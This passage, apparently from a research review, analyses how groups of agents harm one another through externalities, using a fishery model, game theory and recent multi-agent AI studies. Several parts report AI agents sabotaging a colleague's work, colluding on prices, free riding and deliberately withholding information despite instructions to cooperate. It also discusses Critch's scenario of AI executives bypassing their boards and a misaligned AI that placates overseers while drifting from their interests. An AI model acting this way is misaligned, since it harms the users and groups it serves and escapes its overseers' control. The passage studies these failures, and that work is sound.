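Anthropic compared different models but did not compare three agents with one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared separate agents for each user with a single agent for everyone, in four simulated settings where users shared something such as a budget or a group food order. The group did worse with separate agents in all four. Some of this gap may again be due to miscoordination, because a single agent sees everyone's requests. In the food-order setting, some failed orders succeeded when the researchers prevented agents from ordering before reading their messages,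 and more succeeded this way than when the orders were simply rerun.

### Is every externality a specification error?

A critic could say the distinction is only verbal. Boat 1's first-order condition leaves out the loss on boat 2's days. With full reward sharing, that loss would enter boat 1's objective, and it would act as the planner does. So the fleet overfishes because each boat's objective is incomplete, which is a specification error. The same argument applies to the four drivers, whose objectives leave out one another's journeys.

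In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Cecil Pigou described what economists now call an externality, a gap between what an activity yields to the person who carries it out and what it yields to society. A Pigouvian tax closes that gap.

Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the person harmed can pay the person causing the harm to stop, or the person causing it can pay the other to accept it, depending on who has which rights. If bargaining is cheap enough, the two can reach an efficient arrangement without a tax. Buchanan also thought private arrangements could work, but his reason, as Marciano explains, was that people are generally willing to pay for their effects on others. The skippers in the fishery are assumed to lack this willingness.

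Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, criticized economists for using the concept without defining it rigorously. By their definition, an externality exists when one person's welfare depends on an activity that someone else controls. It matters for policy only if the affected person could pay to change the activity and both people would be better off. They called such an externality "Pareto-relevant", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who described an outcome as efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing.

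Members of a group can impose costs on one another without the group having failed, as the boats show. When each boat goes out for four days, boat 1 could cut its time slightly at almost no cost to itself, and boat 2 would gain at a rate of 4 units per day cut. Boat 2 could pay boat 1 to make the cut and still come out ahead. When each goes out for three days, a small cut would cost boat 1 as much as boat 2 would gain, at a rate of 3 units per day, so no deal would benefit both. Each boat still lowers the other's income, but their joint income is as high as it can be.

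This definition does not resolve the critic's objection, because it also covers damage to the seabed. If the fleet cut its time from six days to four, it would lose 4 units of income and prevent 8 units of damage. People who care about the seabed could pay the boats between 4 and 8 units, and everyone would gain. Both of the fishery's faults are Pareto-relevant externalities, so the economists' term does not distinguish between them.

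### The dispute over multipolar failure

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about much larger stakes. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (March 2021) describes disasters that many AI systems cause together. In one scenario, the Production Web, companies hand their management over to AI systems and trade more and more with one another. Faster companies win more business, and board meetings slow a company down, so boards tell their automated chief executives to act without consulting them. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

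In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the scenario depended on an ordinary failure of alignment between each AI system and the people it worked for. Shareholders also need oxygen, so an AI chief executive that served them would explain the danger to the board and work to secure what they needed. If it instead kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted, that would be a textbook case of misalignment. Christiano also doubted that competition was strong enough to cause the disaster, because he thought looking after human needs would cost a company very little.

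Critch replied that the chief executives were following orders, and that the boards gave harmful orders because they had failed to reach a bargain with one another. He argued that aligning each system better with its own board would not produce that bargain. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, but he thought it was easier to make progress on alignment. Critch wanted more researchers to work on cooperation.

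Their disagreement is partly about what happens inside the story. If one decision maker ran all the companies for the combined benefit of their shareholders, it would have no competitors to fear, so it could keep consulting the boards and stop before the oxygen ran out. That would make competition the cause of the disaster. But Critch also describes each company's objective as, loosely, maximising production in its industry. A single manager with that objective for the whole economy would also use up the oxygen, and Christiano's diagnosis would be right. The scenario as written contains elements of both.

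### What one planner changes

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if it harms other people. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. The same system can therefore be directly aligned but not socially aligned, and externalities account for the difference.

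In their example, Mark builds a model that recommends posts on a social network to maximise users' engagement. The model also increases political polarisation. If Mark finds out and carries on, the model is doing what its operator wants, and this is a failure of social alignment. If he is dismayed, the goal he gave it was too narrow, and this is a failure of direct alignment. The model and its effects on users are the same in both cases.

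The critic is therefore right that one can describe the same harm in either way. Boat 1's objective is correct if judged by its owner's income, but lacks a term if judged by the fleet's. Under either description, when one planner takes over both boats and maximises their joint income, the total still falls from eight days to six, not to four.

The planner succeeds only by adding the missing term, but that term was already present in the group, because boat 2's owner always cared about boat 2's income. The planner only has to add up objectives that the boats already have. No way of adding up their incomes will produce a concern for the seabed, which has to come from outside the group. Both failures involve something that an agent's objective leaves out, but they differ in whether any other agent's objective includes it.

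This comparison works only if the planner keeps the agents' existing objectives. Korinek and Balwit use a different benchmark, ideal social alignment, in which society itself operates the AI system and has a complete ranking of the outcomes. In the fishery, such a planner would choose four days directly. That would fix both faults at once, so the improvement would not show how much of the loss came from each.

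The same reasoning explains why aligning each AI system with its own user does not solve every problem. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood show that machines can serve their own principals perfectly and still do badly together. In the group they describe, no user would want to change any machine's goal. The episodes with three agents and one backend are less clear-cut. A user who asks for a backend in Rust probably does not want the agent to attack a colleague's work, and Anthropic notes that ordinary requests carry unstated limits. Some of the sabotage may therefore have been a failure to serve the individual user as well as a failure to coordinate.

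### Groups without an agreed goal

The planner benchmark requires a quantity to optimise, such as total income in the fishery or total travel time in Braess's example. The three users who want different languages for one backend have no such total, and a vote among them might not help. Suppose their full rankings are as follows.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
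| 1 | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
| 2 | Go | TypeScript | Rust |
| 3 | TypeScript | Rust | Go |

Two of the three users prefer Rust to Go, two prefer Go to TypeScript, and two prefer TypeScript to Rust. Whichever language a planner picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that it extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always meet a few modest conditions unless one person decides everything.

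Korinek and Balwit respond that a group can often agree on some comparisons even if it cannot rank every outcome. They call these shared comparisons a partial ordering and require a socially aligned system to respect it. All three users would presumably prefer a working backend in any of the languages to one that keeps breaking while agents fight over it, so the sabotage counts as a loss on any reasonable view of what the group wants. But this shared preference doesn't settle which language should have won, so nobody can say whether the contests that Mythos 5 agents held gave the group the right answer.

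Even a group with an obvious total may disagree about how to share it. Any split of six days earns the two boats a total of 36 units. If the planner gives boat 1 five days and boat 2 one day, they earn 30 and 6. Boat 2's owner made 16 when both owners acted selfishly, so he or she has good reason to object. The planner's result is an improvement for the group only if a unit of income counts equally whoever receives it, which the owners may not accept.

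The answer also depends on who belongs to the group. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

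A price cut is a coordination externality among the sellers because it takes business from the others. A single planner running all the sellers would stop price cuts, and customers would pay more. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about two companies whose AI systems compete for customers. Each company harms the other, but society allows this as long as consumers benefit and both companies obey the law. Price competition is a failure for a group made up only of sellers but a benefit for a group that includes their customers, so someone has to choose the group before applying the planner benchmark. Including everyone affected has a drawback, because larger groups usually agree on less, as Korinek and Balwit point out.

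## When do shared long-term goals stop agents from harming one another?

A goal is shared if each agent cares what happens to the others, and long-term if each cares what happens later. Either condition alone can stop a group from harming itself. In the two-boat fishery, crews that care fully about each other's income will stop at six days in total, even in a season nobody expects to repeat. Crews that care only about their own income can also keep to six days if they expect to go on fishing side by side for long enough. In both cases the fishery still loses 4 units because the crews ignore the seabed.

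### Caring about the other boat's income

Suppose each boat gives the other's income a weight w, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a common objective). Boat 1 then maximises

x1(12 − X) + w·x2(12 − X).

Its first-order condition is the selfish one with an extra term for a fraction w of the loss on boat 2's days: 12 − X − x1 − w·x2 = 0. Boat 2's condition is the mirror image. Adding the two gives 24 − 2X − X − wX = 0, and therefore

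X = 24/(3 + w).

| Weight on the other boat (w) | Days at sea (X) | Joint income | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 34.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 35.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 35.8 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 12 |

A weight of one half recovers more than 80 per cent of the lost income but only about 65 per cent of the true value that sharing can recover. This is because joint income hardly changes near its peak, while each extra day in port prevents another 4 units of damage to the seabed.

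*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) represents reward sharing as a table of weights that set how much of each agent's gain or loss every other agent receives. The weights can come from sympathy or from a contract. In one example, two agents each choose how much to help, from 0 to 1. An agent's loss is the square of its own help plus the square of the amount by which the other's help falls short of 1. Selfish agents give no help and lose 1 each. If they split all losses equally, both choose one half and lose 0.5 each.

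Kwon and colleagues also warn against simply replacing every agent's objective with a common one. A passenger in a self-driving car asked for a short journey for herself, not the lowest average journey time across the city. A designer who raises w may therefore improve the group's performance but serve each user less faithfully.

### How much weight is enough?

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much agents must care about the group before the best joint outcome becomes stable. It adds α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which at least one of the best joint outcomes is an equilibrium. Each player then counts its own payoff 1 + α times and everyone else's α times, so the weight on another player's payoff, relative to its own, is w = α/(1 + α).

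The α required, or selfishness level, is the largest ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss among single-player deviations from a best joint outcome. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting gains the player 1 and reduces the pair's total by 1, so the selfishness level is 1 and w is one half. In the Braess example, the first driver to take the shortcut saves 15 minutes and delays the others by a total of 20 minutes, for a net loss of 5. The level is 3, so drivers who give one another's time a weight of three quarters will leave the shortcut empty.

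No such number exists for the boats. If each starts at three days, a fourth day gains boat 1 two units and lowers the pair's total by one, a ratio of 2. An extra half day gains boat 1 1.25 units and lowers the total by 0.25, a ratio of 5, and for a tenth of a day the ratio is 29. The ratio keeps growing as the extension shrinks, so however large α is, boat 1 still benefits from some small extension. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The fishery has the same structure.

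The level is infinite only because it measures what it takes to reach the best outcome exactly. A weight of 0.75 already brings the boats within 0.2 units of the highest joint income. If the skippers could choose only whole days, the level would drop to 2, and a weight of two thirds would keep each of them at three days.

When agents can agree by contract to share rewards, we can instead measure how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still having reason to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call the largest such share the self-interest level. Their test is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's because it requires cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

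In complicated settings nobody can work this out by algebra, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training artificial agents in simulated worlds. In one world, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster where more remain and never grow back in a patch that the agents strip bare. The researchers first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding more. The apples lasted in all five training runs with up to four agents, but ran out with five or more.

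The researchers then made the seven agents exchange growing shares of their rewards. When each agent kept 33 per cent and divided the rest equally among the others, the group's average reward was 295. When each kept 29 per cent, it rose to 540. In the terms used for the boats, the required weight is between about 0.33 and 0.4. In another world, Clean Up, agents must sometimes stop picking apples to clean a river, and the required weight is between 0.4 and 0.5. These estimates are rough because each setting had only five training runs.

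Both groups did best at roughly these thresholds and slightly worse when every agent received an equal share of all rewards. The researchers suspect that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples finds it hard to learn which of its own actions helped, and may become lazy. If so, full sharing does worse because of how the agents learn, and agents that could work out the consequences of their actions would not have this problem.

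### Looking ahead without sharing

Now suppose both skippers are selfish again, but the season repeats. They agree to go out for three days each, and after any breach both return to four days a season permanently. A boat that keeps the agreement earns 18 every season. If the other boat goes out for three days, the most profitable breach is to go out for 4.5, which earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 that season and 16 every season after.

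Let δ be the weight a skipper gives to next season's income relative to this season's. It can reflect patience or the chance that there will be a next season. Keeping the agreement pays if

18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 18 ≥ 20.25 − 4.25δ, so δ must be at least 2.25/4.25 = 9/17, or about 0.53. A skipper who values next season's income at just over half of this season's therefore has reason to hold back. Less patient skippers can sustain a weaker agreement. At δ = 0.25, for example, they can limit the total to about 7.1 days.

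Combining the two conditions helps only slightly. If the boats give each other's income a weight of one half, they are less tempted to commit a breach, but the punishment is also milder, because they would overfish less afterwards. The patience needed to sustain six days falls only from 0.53 to 0.505.

By the folk theorem in economics, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a repeated game that they would not sustain in a single round. The threat of retaliation works only if the game has no known end. In a final season, neither skipper has anything to lose by going out for four days. Both know this, so the threat can't enforce an agreement in the season before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

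The selfish outcome can also persist when the game is repeated. Two skippers who each expect the other to go out for four days every season will both do so, however patient they are. If they agree on six days in total, many splits can hold, and they may disagree about which to adopt. With enough patience, each skipper has reason to comply with any split that earns them more than the 16 units they would get under selfish play, which here means more than two and two thirds days. Willis and colleagues (2023) add that shirking is often hard to detect and that selfish agents may punish those who cooperate.

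Experiments with AI agents give some support to these doubts. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that punishing agents in a simulated town for their crimes did not change what they did next, although the finding comes from one model and mostly from one persistent offender.

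The threshold of 9/17 assumes that the fish recover fully between seasons. If depletion carries over to the next season, overfishing also reduces the offender's own later catch, and patience alone may preserve the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that selfish users who do not exhaust a resource may still earn less than they would under a joint plan. The agents in that paper drained a shared energy reserve as if they were impatient.

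GovSim, an early test of whether language models look ahead in this way, simulates five copies of one model sharing a renewable resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each agent as trying to take as much as it can and to survive, while the group needs the resource to last. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced GovSim, tested models that are now several generations old. It reported that all but the most powerful models exhausted the resource and that even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

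GovSim tested whether its agents were failing to foresee the consequences of their choices by adding a prompt that told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink next month. The agents made the resource last longer with this prompt, even though it didn't ask them to care about anyone else.

In one environment from the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, agents needed only foresight to cooperate. They could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so over time even a selfish agent does better by eating green. Agents that trained together from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones came many steps later. Exchanging rewards did not help. It helped to start training with a single agent, which receives the whole 2 from a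 green mushroom, and add the others gradually.

### Several equilibria under one goal

When w = 1, the boats' two first-order conditions become the same equation. It fixes the total at six days but not how the boats divide them, so even devoted crews can miscoordinate. At any lower weight, the only equilibrium has both boats out for equal time. At a weight of 0.99 the total is 6.02 days, so in this example the crews lose almost nothing by staying slightly selfish.

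A group with a shared goal can also get stuck in a bad outcome. Apt and Schäfer describe a game with two options, A and B, in which both players get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can raise either player's payoff by switching alone, so the bad outcome remains an equilibrium however much weight each player gives to the other's payoff.

Greater concern for one another can even create a bad equilibrium. Suppose two offices exchange files and could each move to a new format. If neither moves, each gets a benefit of 2, and if both move, each gets 4. An office that moves alone gets 3, but the other can no longer open its files and gets nothing. Selfish offices both move, since each does better by moving whatever the other does. Now suppose each office gives the other's benefit a weight of at least one half. Moving alone would raise its own benefit by 1 but reduce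 the other's by 2, so it keeps the old format for the other's sake. If both reason this way, they remain at 2 each.

In 2010, Caragiannis and colleagues reported a similar effect in congestion games, which include the Braess example. They found that making players partly altruistic can worsen the worst equilibrium. This does not happen with the two boats, whose true value rises steadily with w, so whether a little more concern helps depends on the situation.

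### Facts that only some members know

Agents who share a goal may each hold facts that the others need. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem under the name team theory. A team has a single payoff, but each member sees only part of the situation and follows a rule for acting on what they see. The aim is to find the set of rules with the highest average payoff. Even the best rules can fall short of what one fully informed planner would achieve, so comparing a team with such a planner can make the team look more divided than it is.

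*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this shortfall with language models. The researchers built decision problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified the smallest set of facts that settles each one. In a tax problem, for example, one fact was that a worker named George had received $5,012. They gave either all the facts to one model or each fact to a different member of a team whose coordinator could question one member at a time.

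Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, dividing the facts among team members lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. When members had to find their facts in longer documents, the rate fell by a further 19.9 points. These gaps reflect everything that changes when a team replaces one model, including the coordinator's choice of questions as well as members' failures to speak up. Park and colleagues also trained some agents with a reward that depended only on the final decision. The agents learned to participate more and got better at choosing who should speak, so at least some of the loss comes from a lack of skill.

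Psychologists have long studied a harder version, the hidden profile, in which the facts everybody knows favour the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of such studies with people, which found that groups spent much more time on what they all knew than on what only one member knew, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

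Anthropic gave the same kind of task to groups of four agents, who discussed a decision such as whom to hire and then voted between two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, while groups running on other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups were failing to combine what their members knew. Either the member with the decisive fact did not press it, or the others preferred the apparent consensus. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that more capable models are better at combining facts, though they still sometimes fail.

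### Effort that the others do not pay for

Members of a group may agree on what they want, but each may still bear the burden of their own work. Suppose an hour's work by one of two partners earns their firm $30 and costs that partner the equivalent of $20 in effort. The partners gain $10 between them, but if they split the firm's income equally, the one who works gets $15 for $20 of effort and would rather rest.

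Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when partners cannot observe one another's effort and divide the whole income among themselves, no way of dividing it gives every partner enough reason to work. One solution is to have an outsider keep part of the money when the total falls short.

Partners who care about each other have less need of one. If the working partner gives the other's $15 at least a third of the weight they give their own money, the hour becomes worth working. Caring about the other partner's income is different from having a stake in the firm's income, which both partners already had.

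The public-goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each player may put money into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among them. With a multiplier of 1.6, two players must give each other's payoff a weight of 0.25 before they will contribute everything. The required weight rises to about 0.56 for seven players and about 0.63 for very large groups. But in a prisoner's dilemma that Apt and Schäfer also analyse, where each cooperator gives a fixed benefit to every other player, the required weight falls as the group grows.

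In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one language model play the public-goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per player. In each round, the agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in a round if it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less.

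| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (% of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

None of the four conventional models in the study ever free rode, while the models trained to reason at length often did. Punishment did not always leave groups better off. Groups of o3-mini on its high setting contributed more than half their tokens but earned only about 37 a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if every agent had free ridden. This was probably because each token an agent spent on punishment took three more from its target.

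These results show what each model tends to do when given no goal. They cannot show whether a shared goal prevents free riding, because the prompts deliberately named none. Such generosity may also be a habit. In a related game where a group must raise enough money to avert a loss, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that most models contributed roughly a fair share whatever the risk of the loss, even when there was no risk. Groups of these agents often failed to raise enough if one partner stopped contributing in the last round.

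### Telling agents to share a goal

Agents told to pursue a common goal may not pursue it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by removing nearly every other obstacle to cooperation. They told ten copies of one model to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent earned revenue by completing tasks that required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Asking for a piece and sending one were free, and a public list showed who had what.

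Because agents lost nothing by sending information, a selfish agent had no reason to refuse, and even slight concern for the group would have been a reason to send it. The selfishness level is zero by Apt and Schäfer's measure. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79 per cent as many, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. General ability did not predict the score across the eight models tested.

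Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 groups reached 95 per cent of the ceiling, so they knew how to ask for information and complete tasks. The groups reached 15 per cent when a program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them. The agents' private notes also contained explicit decisions to withhold information.

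The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. Its groups fell from 50 to 17 per cent when a program took over the requests, even though they had answered about 95 per cent of requests in ordinary runs. Automating the requests must have changed something besides the agents' opportunity to withhold.

Different remedies helped with the two problems. A step-by-step protocol for when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the work. Models that withheld information despite the instruction to serve the group shared more of it once the sender received a small bonus.

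## Can shared long-term goals correct a wrong objective?

Sharing alone cannot correct a wrong objective. Reward sharing changes how much each agent cares about objectives that already exist in the group, and if all of those objectives leave out the same thing, so does any weighted sum of them. For example, no weighting of the two boats' incomes accounts for the seabed.

The group might avoid this problem if it adopted the true goal as its shared goal, if the neglected harm eventually reduced the income that everyone already counts, or if members with different objectives corrected one another's mistakes.

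### Mixing identical objectives

Kwon and colleagues consider fully cooperative games, in which every agent already has the same objective, g. If an agent receives weights a and b on two copies of g, its new objective is a·g + b·g, or (a + b)g. Multiplying an objective by a positive number does not change which choice is best, so the equilibria stay the same. They compare the effect to a change in learning rate, the size of the steps an agent takes as it learns, and conclude that mixing rewards cannot give such a group a different goal.

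This argument covers only weighted sums, but a more complex rule for dividing the money would face a similar problem. Each boat earns 16 whether both go out for two days or both for four. A payment scheme based only on the two incomes must therefore pay the crews the same for the best possible season as for one with a true value of zero.

### Which goals mixing can reach

Mixing can do more when the agents' objectives differ. Kwon and colleagues studied this in the helping game from the previous section, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which selfish agents give no help. They picked a target amount of help for each agent, such as 0.3 from one and 0.4 from the other, and asked whether some division of the losses would make those amounts the only equilibrium.

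Suppose agent 1 keeps a share a of its own loss and passes the rest to agent 2, while agent 2 keeps a share b of its own and passes on the rest. Agent 1 then bears a of its own loss and 1 − b of agent 2's. Their best choices are

x1 = (1 − b)/(1 − b + a) and x2 = (1 − a)/(1 − a + b).

Both are above one half when a + b is less than 1, so the agents either both give more than half, both give less than half, or both give exactly half. Each target of this kind can be reached by some division of the losses, but no division leads one agent to give 0.8 and the other 0.2.

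This limit exists because every part of a loss has to be assigned to some agent. Kwon and colleagues prove that mixing can reach any target if part of a loss can be left unassigned. To get 0.8 and 0.2, for example, agent 1 could bear 20 per cent of its own loss and 80 per cent of agent 2's. Agent 2 would bear 20 per cent of its own loss and 5 per cent of agent 1's, and the other 75 per cent of agent 1's loss would be assigned to neither agent.

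Someone who sets the weights with a target in mind can thus move a group to an outcome that none of its members was aiming for. In the boat example, total time at sea is 24/(3 + w) days, where w is the weight each crew gives the other's income, so a weight of 3 would reduce it to four days. The crews would then do the right thing for the seabed without knowing that it mattered. But crews with a common goal have a weight of 1, and only someone who already knew about the damage would have a reason to make them care more about the other boat's income than their own.

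### The traffic experiment

Kwon and colleagues also tried mixing on four simulated drivers in Braess's road network, where a new shortcut slows everyone down. Each driver's only objective was a short journey. A learning algorithm called D3C adjusted what share of the others' journey times counted toward each driver's objective, to serve a goal the researchers had set for the group. They tried four group goals: total journey time, inequality between drivers, the sum of these two, and carbon emissions.

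The emissions were hypothetical. The researchers placed one tree on each of the two old routes and two on the shortcut, and each tree cancelled out the emissions of one car. Emissions are therefore zero if two drivers take the shortcut and one drives on each old route. With the journey times given earlier, the drivers' journeys then total 270 minutes, 10 more than the minimum.

Over ten training runs, D3C achieved the lowest emissions when emissions were its goal, although no driver cared about them and journeys took longer. The researchers supplied the information about emissions, and the algorithm used it to choose the weights. As with the boats at a weight of 3, sharing steered agents towards a goal that somebody else had already specified.

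Training on journey time plus inequality produced shorter journeys than training on journey time alone. This surprised Kwon and colleagues, who expected each of the four goals to give the best score on its own measure, as the other three did. They suggest that the inequality term acts as a regulariser, an extra term that helps the algorithm settle on a good solution.

The network makes this plausible, because all four journeys are equally long in the fastest arrangement. Equality alone does not identify that arrangement, since the journeys are also equal when all four drivers take the shortcut. The extra term seems to have helped the algorithm search for the minimum of a measure that was already correct, so this is not a case of correcting a wrong objective.

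The result was similar in Clean Up, the environment with apple pickers and a dirty river. Agents trained for total reward plus equality had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners. Kwon and colleagues suspect this was because the agents had learned to take turns.

### Making the true goal the shared goal

If both crews adopt X(12 − X) − 4X as their common objective, they stop at four days and both failures disappear. Sharing the objective removes only the harm that the boats do to each other. The term 4X corrects the other failure, and a single boat fishing alone would need the same correction. Adding that term creates a new specification, which somebody has to know enough to write.

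A better specification can be valuable. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that trained its recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day comparison with the existing system, reported satisfaction rose and reported dissatisfaction fell. Watch time, the platform's old measure, also rose, so at least for that week the platform did not have to sacrifice it to improve satisfaction.

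Questionnaire answers are still a proxy, though. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) assumes that satisfaction labels are biased, and reports further gains from adding a correction to a recommender already aligned with satisfaction. Those gains are in retention, watch time, likes, comments and similar measures. Platforms could already count such behaviour before they asked users how satisfied they were, so the gains are weak evidence that the corrected labels are closer to the truth.

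Organisations also tend to simplify a goal when they write it down. John and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Wendy Higgins and her co-authors call "proxy pruning", in which hard questions about what a score means gradually drop out, leaving a number that is easy to communicate. Sharing a goal may make this worse, because a goal that many agents have to understand in the same way needs to be simple.

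### When the harm comes back

A longer horizon can sometimes do what sharing cannot. Suppose that a damaged seabed means fewer fish, so that each day at sea this season lowers the two boats' joint income next season by 4 units, whatever they do then. A planner who cares only about income, and gives next season's income a weight of 0.9, will maximise

X(12 − X) − 0.9 × 4X = X(8.4 − X).

This peaks at X = 4.2. The true value of the season is then 4.2 × (8 − 4.2) = 15.96, only 0.04 below the maximum. Damage to the seabed now affects something the planner cares about, even though nobody has told the planner to care about the seabed itself.

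More generally, if the planner's calculation includes a fraction d of the damage, the planner chooses 6 − 2d days and the loss of true value is 4(1 − d)². The fraction is smaller if only part of the damage ever affects income, or if the effect comes late.

| What the damage does to income | Fraction counted (d) | Days at sea (X) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it lowers income next season | 0.9 | 4.2 | 15.96 |
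| Half of it lowers income next season | 0.45 | 5.1 | 14.79 |
| All of it lowers income ten seasons later | 0.35 | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| None of it ever affects income | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Even a partial or late return recovers a good part of the 4 units. Sharing still matters because both boats lose income, and a selfish skipper would count only their own boat's loss. In the last row, however, patience does not help.

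Companies that recommend content have tried both longer planning and longer-term measures. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a recommender that plans over a user's whole session with one that picks the best next video, in a test on a platform with 40 million users. Planning ahead raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent. The paper interprets this as greater satisfaction as well as engagement. But both figures count what users did, so they mostly support the narrower conclusion that a recommender can raise a measure further by planning further ahead.

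*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest changed the measure used to train a recommender so that it took account of whether people came back to content they had seen. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, this longer-term measure produced a small increase in clicks on revisited content, roughly 1 per cent. The effect was larger over seven days than within the same day.

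Training directly on whether users keep returning is hard because return visits are rare, come late and have many causes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) therefore looks for early signs of lasting activity. The researchers studied people who seldom used a platform, about 4 per cent of whom later became regular users, and checked which behaviour came before the change. Several shallow signals of interest reversed direction once the researchers controlled for how much content people had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained good signs. Short-term signals can thus mislead a company even about its own long-term interests, and a longer horizon gives it a reason to replace them.

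Whether a shared goal of long-term retention also helps users depends on what harmed users do. If they leave, retention falls and the company can see the harm, but if they stay out of habit, the same harm may raise retention. John and colleagues make a related point about a proposed button that would let users tell a social media company which kinds of content they do not want to see. They think it would bring the service closer to what users want, but that companies may not offer it because it would not make them money.

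The threat of bankruptcy keeps a firm's internal targets in check, but it protects only what profit depends on. Bankruptcy is an extreme case of harm that returns to whoever caused it. John and colleagues add that when selection pressure is weak, firms can survive for a long time despite wasteful competition over a proxy.

### Different proxies, different errors

A shared proxy also leads everyone to make the same mistakes. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the damage. They point out that the brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. Each is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but the combination works better than any one of them pursued to excess, as in addiction. They also cite evidence that human groups solve problems better if people work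 alone for a while before combining their solutions. They recommend that AI systems also have different objectives and ways of operating.

Suppose two crews now both care about joint income, but crew 1 ignores the seabed and crew 2 believes that each day at sea does 8 units of damage, twice the real figure. The average of their objectives is X(12 − X) − 4X, which is the true goal. A planner who used this average would choose four days, whereas making crew 1's objective the common one would lead to six days, and crew 2's would lead to two.

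But the errors cancel only if somebody combines the two views before the boats leave port. If each crew acts on its own view, crew 1 wants a total of six days and crew 2 a total of two. Crew 2 stays at home and crew 1 goes out for all six days, so the more careful crew has no effect on the total. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues see the need for some way of combining views, and compare a part of the brain that chooses between competing goals to a parliament.

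In their reply, John and colleagues accept that using diverse proxies can reduce the risk of proxy failure or slow it down, because the proxies' weaknesses may offset one another, but they doubt that diversity can remove the risk. If a system makes consistent decisions, one can describe its many proxies as a single combined score, and agents can exploit that score like any other. A system could avoid this by letting its proxies conflict, but its decisions would then be inconsistent. It could also change proxies from time to time, before agents learn how to exploit them.

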